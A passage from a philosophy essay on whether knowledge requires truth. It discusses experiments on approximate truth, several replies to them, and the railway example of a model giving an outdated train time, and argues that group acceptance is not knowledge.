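Some philosophers want to loosen the truth condition without abandoning it. Buckwalter and Turri (2020), in *Knowledge and Truth*, point out that people constantly approximate. Someone says that it is 9:03 when it is 9:02:58, or that her mailbox is 2 feet from the curb when it is 1.95 feet. These statements are strictly false, so if only truths can be known, she doesn't know them, and the same goes for many measurements, dates and times. To avoid this conclusion, Buckwalter and Turri propose that a person can know something false if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. A child in a classroom may know that pi is 3.14, while an engineer designing a satellite navigation system does not.

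*Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth* tested the idea in two experiments. In one of the five stories in the first, Drew, an engineer, needs the length of a foundation, either to the exact inch or to within 10 inches. The foundation is 9,910 inches long, and Drew uses either that figure or 9,905. Participants rated their agreement that Drew knows the length, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers tested 829 people and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension question. In the second experiment, 405 people read a similar story about the cost of a ticket and chose between "knows" and "only thinks he knows".

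| | First experiment: average rating | Second experiment: chose "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer, exact figure needed** | 6.32 | 90% |
| **True answer, rough figure enough** | 6.14 | 87% |
| **False answer, rough figure enough** | 4.41 | 62% |
| **False answer, exact figure needed** | 3.35 | 35% |

The third row is surprising. When a rough figure was enough, most people said that Drew knew, even though his answer was false. The 62% could have said that he only thought he knew, so it's hard to explain their choice as adopting his point of view. Still, an average of 4.41 is only a little above the neutral point of 4, and a true answer scored much higher. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that truth may be a typical feature of knowledge that some genuine examples lack, as flight is for birds, but they say the results don't settle the matter.

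Goh and Choo (2022), in *Addressing two recent challenges to the factive account of knowledge*, reply that the question "Does Drew know the length?" doesn't say what he is supposed to know. Participants may have thought he knew that the foundation was approximately 9,905 inches long, or that 9,905 would fit. Both are true when the tolerance is 10 inches, but neither is true when he needs the exact inch, which explains the lower ratings there. Goh and Choo answer the sceptical argument in the same way. People who say that it is 9:03 usually believe that it is about 9:03, and they can know that. Littlejohn, in *Knowing the facts, alternative and otherwise*, also denies that cases of approximation show that anyone can know a falsehood.

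Goh and Choo add that participants had just rated whether Drew's figure was "adequate enough to fit", which could have prompted them to think about fit. That can't explain the result of the second experiment, which asked only one question. But their main point still applies there, and researchers could test it by asking whether Drew knows that the foundation is *exactly* 9,905 inches long. Goh and Choo expect people to say no, and they are probably right. Buckwalter and Turri themselves recommend testing more specific claims of this kind.

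Near-truth also causes trouble for inference. If Drew can know anything within 10 inches of the truth, he can know that the foundation is exactly 9,905 inches long, and a colleague can know that it is exactly 9,912, which contradicts what Drew knows. According to Goh and Choo, Michael Shaffer has objected that the theory lets people know contradictions. Small errors also add up. If Drew orders material for ten such foundations, each 5 inches short, he will be 50 inches short in total. If he instead knew that each foundation was "about 9,905 inches" long, he would know to keep track of the margin.

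Even if Buckwalter and Turri are right, their view doesn't support the acceptance reading. They insist that approximations must still be judged against the truth. Whether 9,905 is close enough depends on Drew's purpose and the length of the foundation, not on who has approved the figure. The clerks' 10.40 is wrong by 25 minutes, which isn't close enough for a passenger who arrives at 10.35. Bricker shows why an approximation has to be close as well as useful. A hiker who thinks her destination is 60 miles away, when it is 15, may pack plenty of food and arrive in excellent condition, but nobody would say she knew how far it was.

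### Agents who can't check

The best case for dropping the truth condition is that people and machines can check very little. Suppose that two railways use identical copies of a model with identical information, and both copies give 10.40 as the departure time of the last train. One railway changed that time an hour ago, and neither copy had access to the change. If only the copy with the correct answer counts as knowing, the distinction depends on a fact that played no part in how either copy reached its answer.

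People are often in the same position. When they have to decide, they can only examine their grounds, look for contrary evidence, and consider how bad a mistake would be. So perhaps, for agents like these, knowledge is just well-justified belief.

The argument is right that the two copies are equally reasonable, and it would be unfair to blame one and praise the other. But "justified" already describes what they have in common. Passengers also need a word for the difference, because those on one of the railways will miss their train. The argument doesn't support the acceptance reading either, since the copies' grounds would be just as good if the clerks had rejected their answers.

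Bricker, who asks whether knowledge is a state of mind, gives a further reason to doubt that dropping the truth condition would help. If knowledge is a state of mind and requires truth, distant events can change a person's state of mind without her noticing. When Abraham Lincoln died at 7:22 a.m. on 15 April 1865, people all over the world stopped knowing that he was president, although nothing had changed in their heads. Many philosophers find this hard to accept and blame the truth condition.

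Bricker tries three weaker conditions, and the same problem arises with each. If knowledge requires only near-truth, Lincoln's death still ends people's knowledge that he is president, because "Lincoln is president" is then nowhere near true. If it requires only adequacy for a purpose, a settler on a remote frontier may keep her knowledge until the news arrives, but an office worker loses her knowledge of the door code the moment someone changes it, wherever she is. If knowledge is what a community endorses, a woman at home with pneumonia stops knowing that Lincoln is president when everyone else in her frontier town hears of his death at a meeting and stops believing it, although she hasn't heard the news.

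Replacing truth with acceptance therefore doesn't solve the problem for an agent with limited access to the truth. A model can't detect that its clerks changed their minds an hour ago, just as it can't detect that the railway changed the timetable. On the acceptance reading, the clerks' change of mind is enough to end the model's knowledge.

Fantl and McGrath (2023), in *Radical Knowledge Minimalism*, go further than anyone else discussed here and argue that knowledge requires neither truth nor justification nor belief. They cite counterexamples to each condition, and claim that their account is simpler, avoids scepticism and explains why knowledge is valuable. Their account does not support the acceptance reading, which would have to add acceptance by evaluators as a condition and so lose some of the simplicity that makes the account appealing.

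### Knowledge or accepted answer?

Acceptance is still useful without truth. A group can accept an answer, record the date, act on it together and move on to other questions. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described an attitude suited to this in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, explains that to accept p, in Cohen's sense, is to adopt a policy of using p as a premise, without necessarily judging it to be true. Unlike belief, acceptance can be adopted at will and for practical reasons. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics for many calculations without believing it. Peters's own example is someone who accepts that a chatbot is conscious as a precaution.

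Evaluators usually accept an answer because they believe it, but Cohen's distinction between acceptance and belief shows that they needn't. Suppose the railway's managers want nobody to miss the last train, so they decide that all staff and software should treat 10.05 as its departure time, although they correctly believe that it leaves at 10.15. If acceptance in Cohen's sense were enough for knowledge, a model that answered "10.05" would know that the train leaves at 10.05, even though the managers who accepted the answer think it is false. A defender of the acceptance reading can avoid this by requiring evaluators to believe what they accept. But to believe an answer is to take it to be true, so her evaluators would be trying to meet the truth condition that she has removed from "know".

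According to Bricker, Kusch has suggested that tying knowledge to particular communities may be the next stage in the widening of the concept that Craig described, but it seems more like a reversal of that widening. A passenger who has never met the clerks can use the information that the last train leaves at 10.15, but if she learns only that 10.40 counts as knowledge among the clerks, she also has to find out how reliable they are before she can use it.

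So it would be better to call what remains something else. "Accepted answer" is accurate if it is given with the group that accepted it and the date, and "working assumption" suits the managers' 10.05. The railway could then list 10.40 as the answer that three clerks accepted on Monday and withdrew on Wednesday, without anyone having to say that the model once knew the wrong time.
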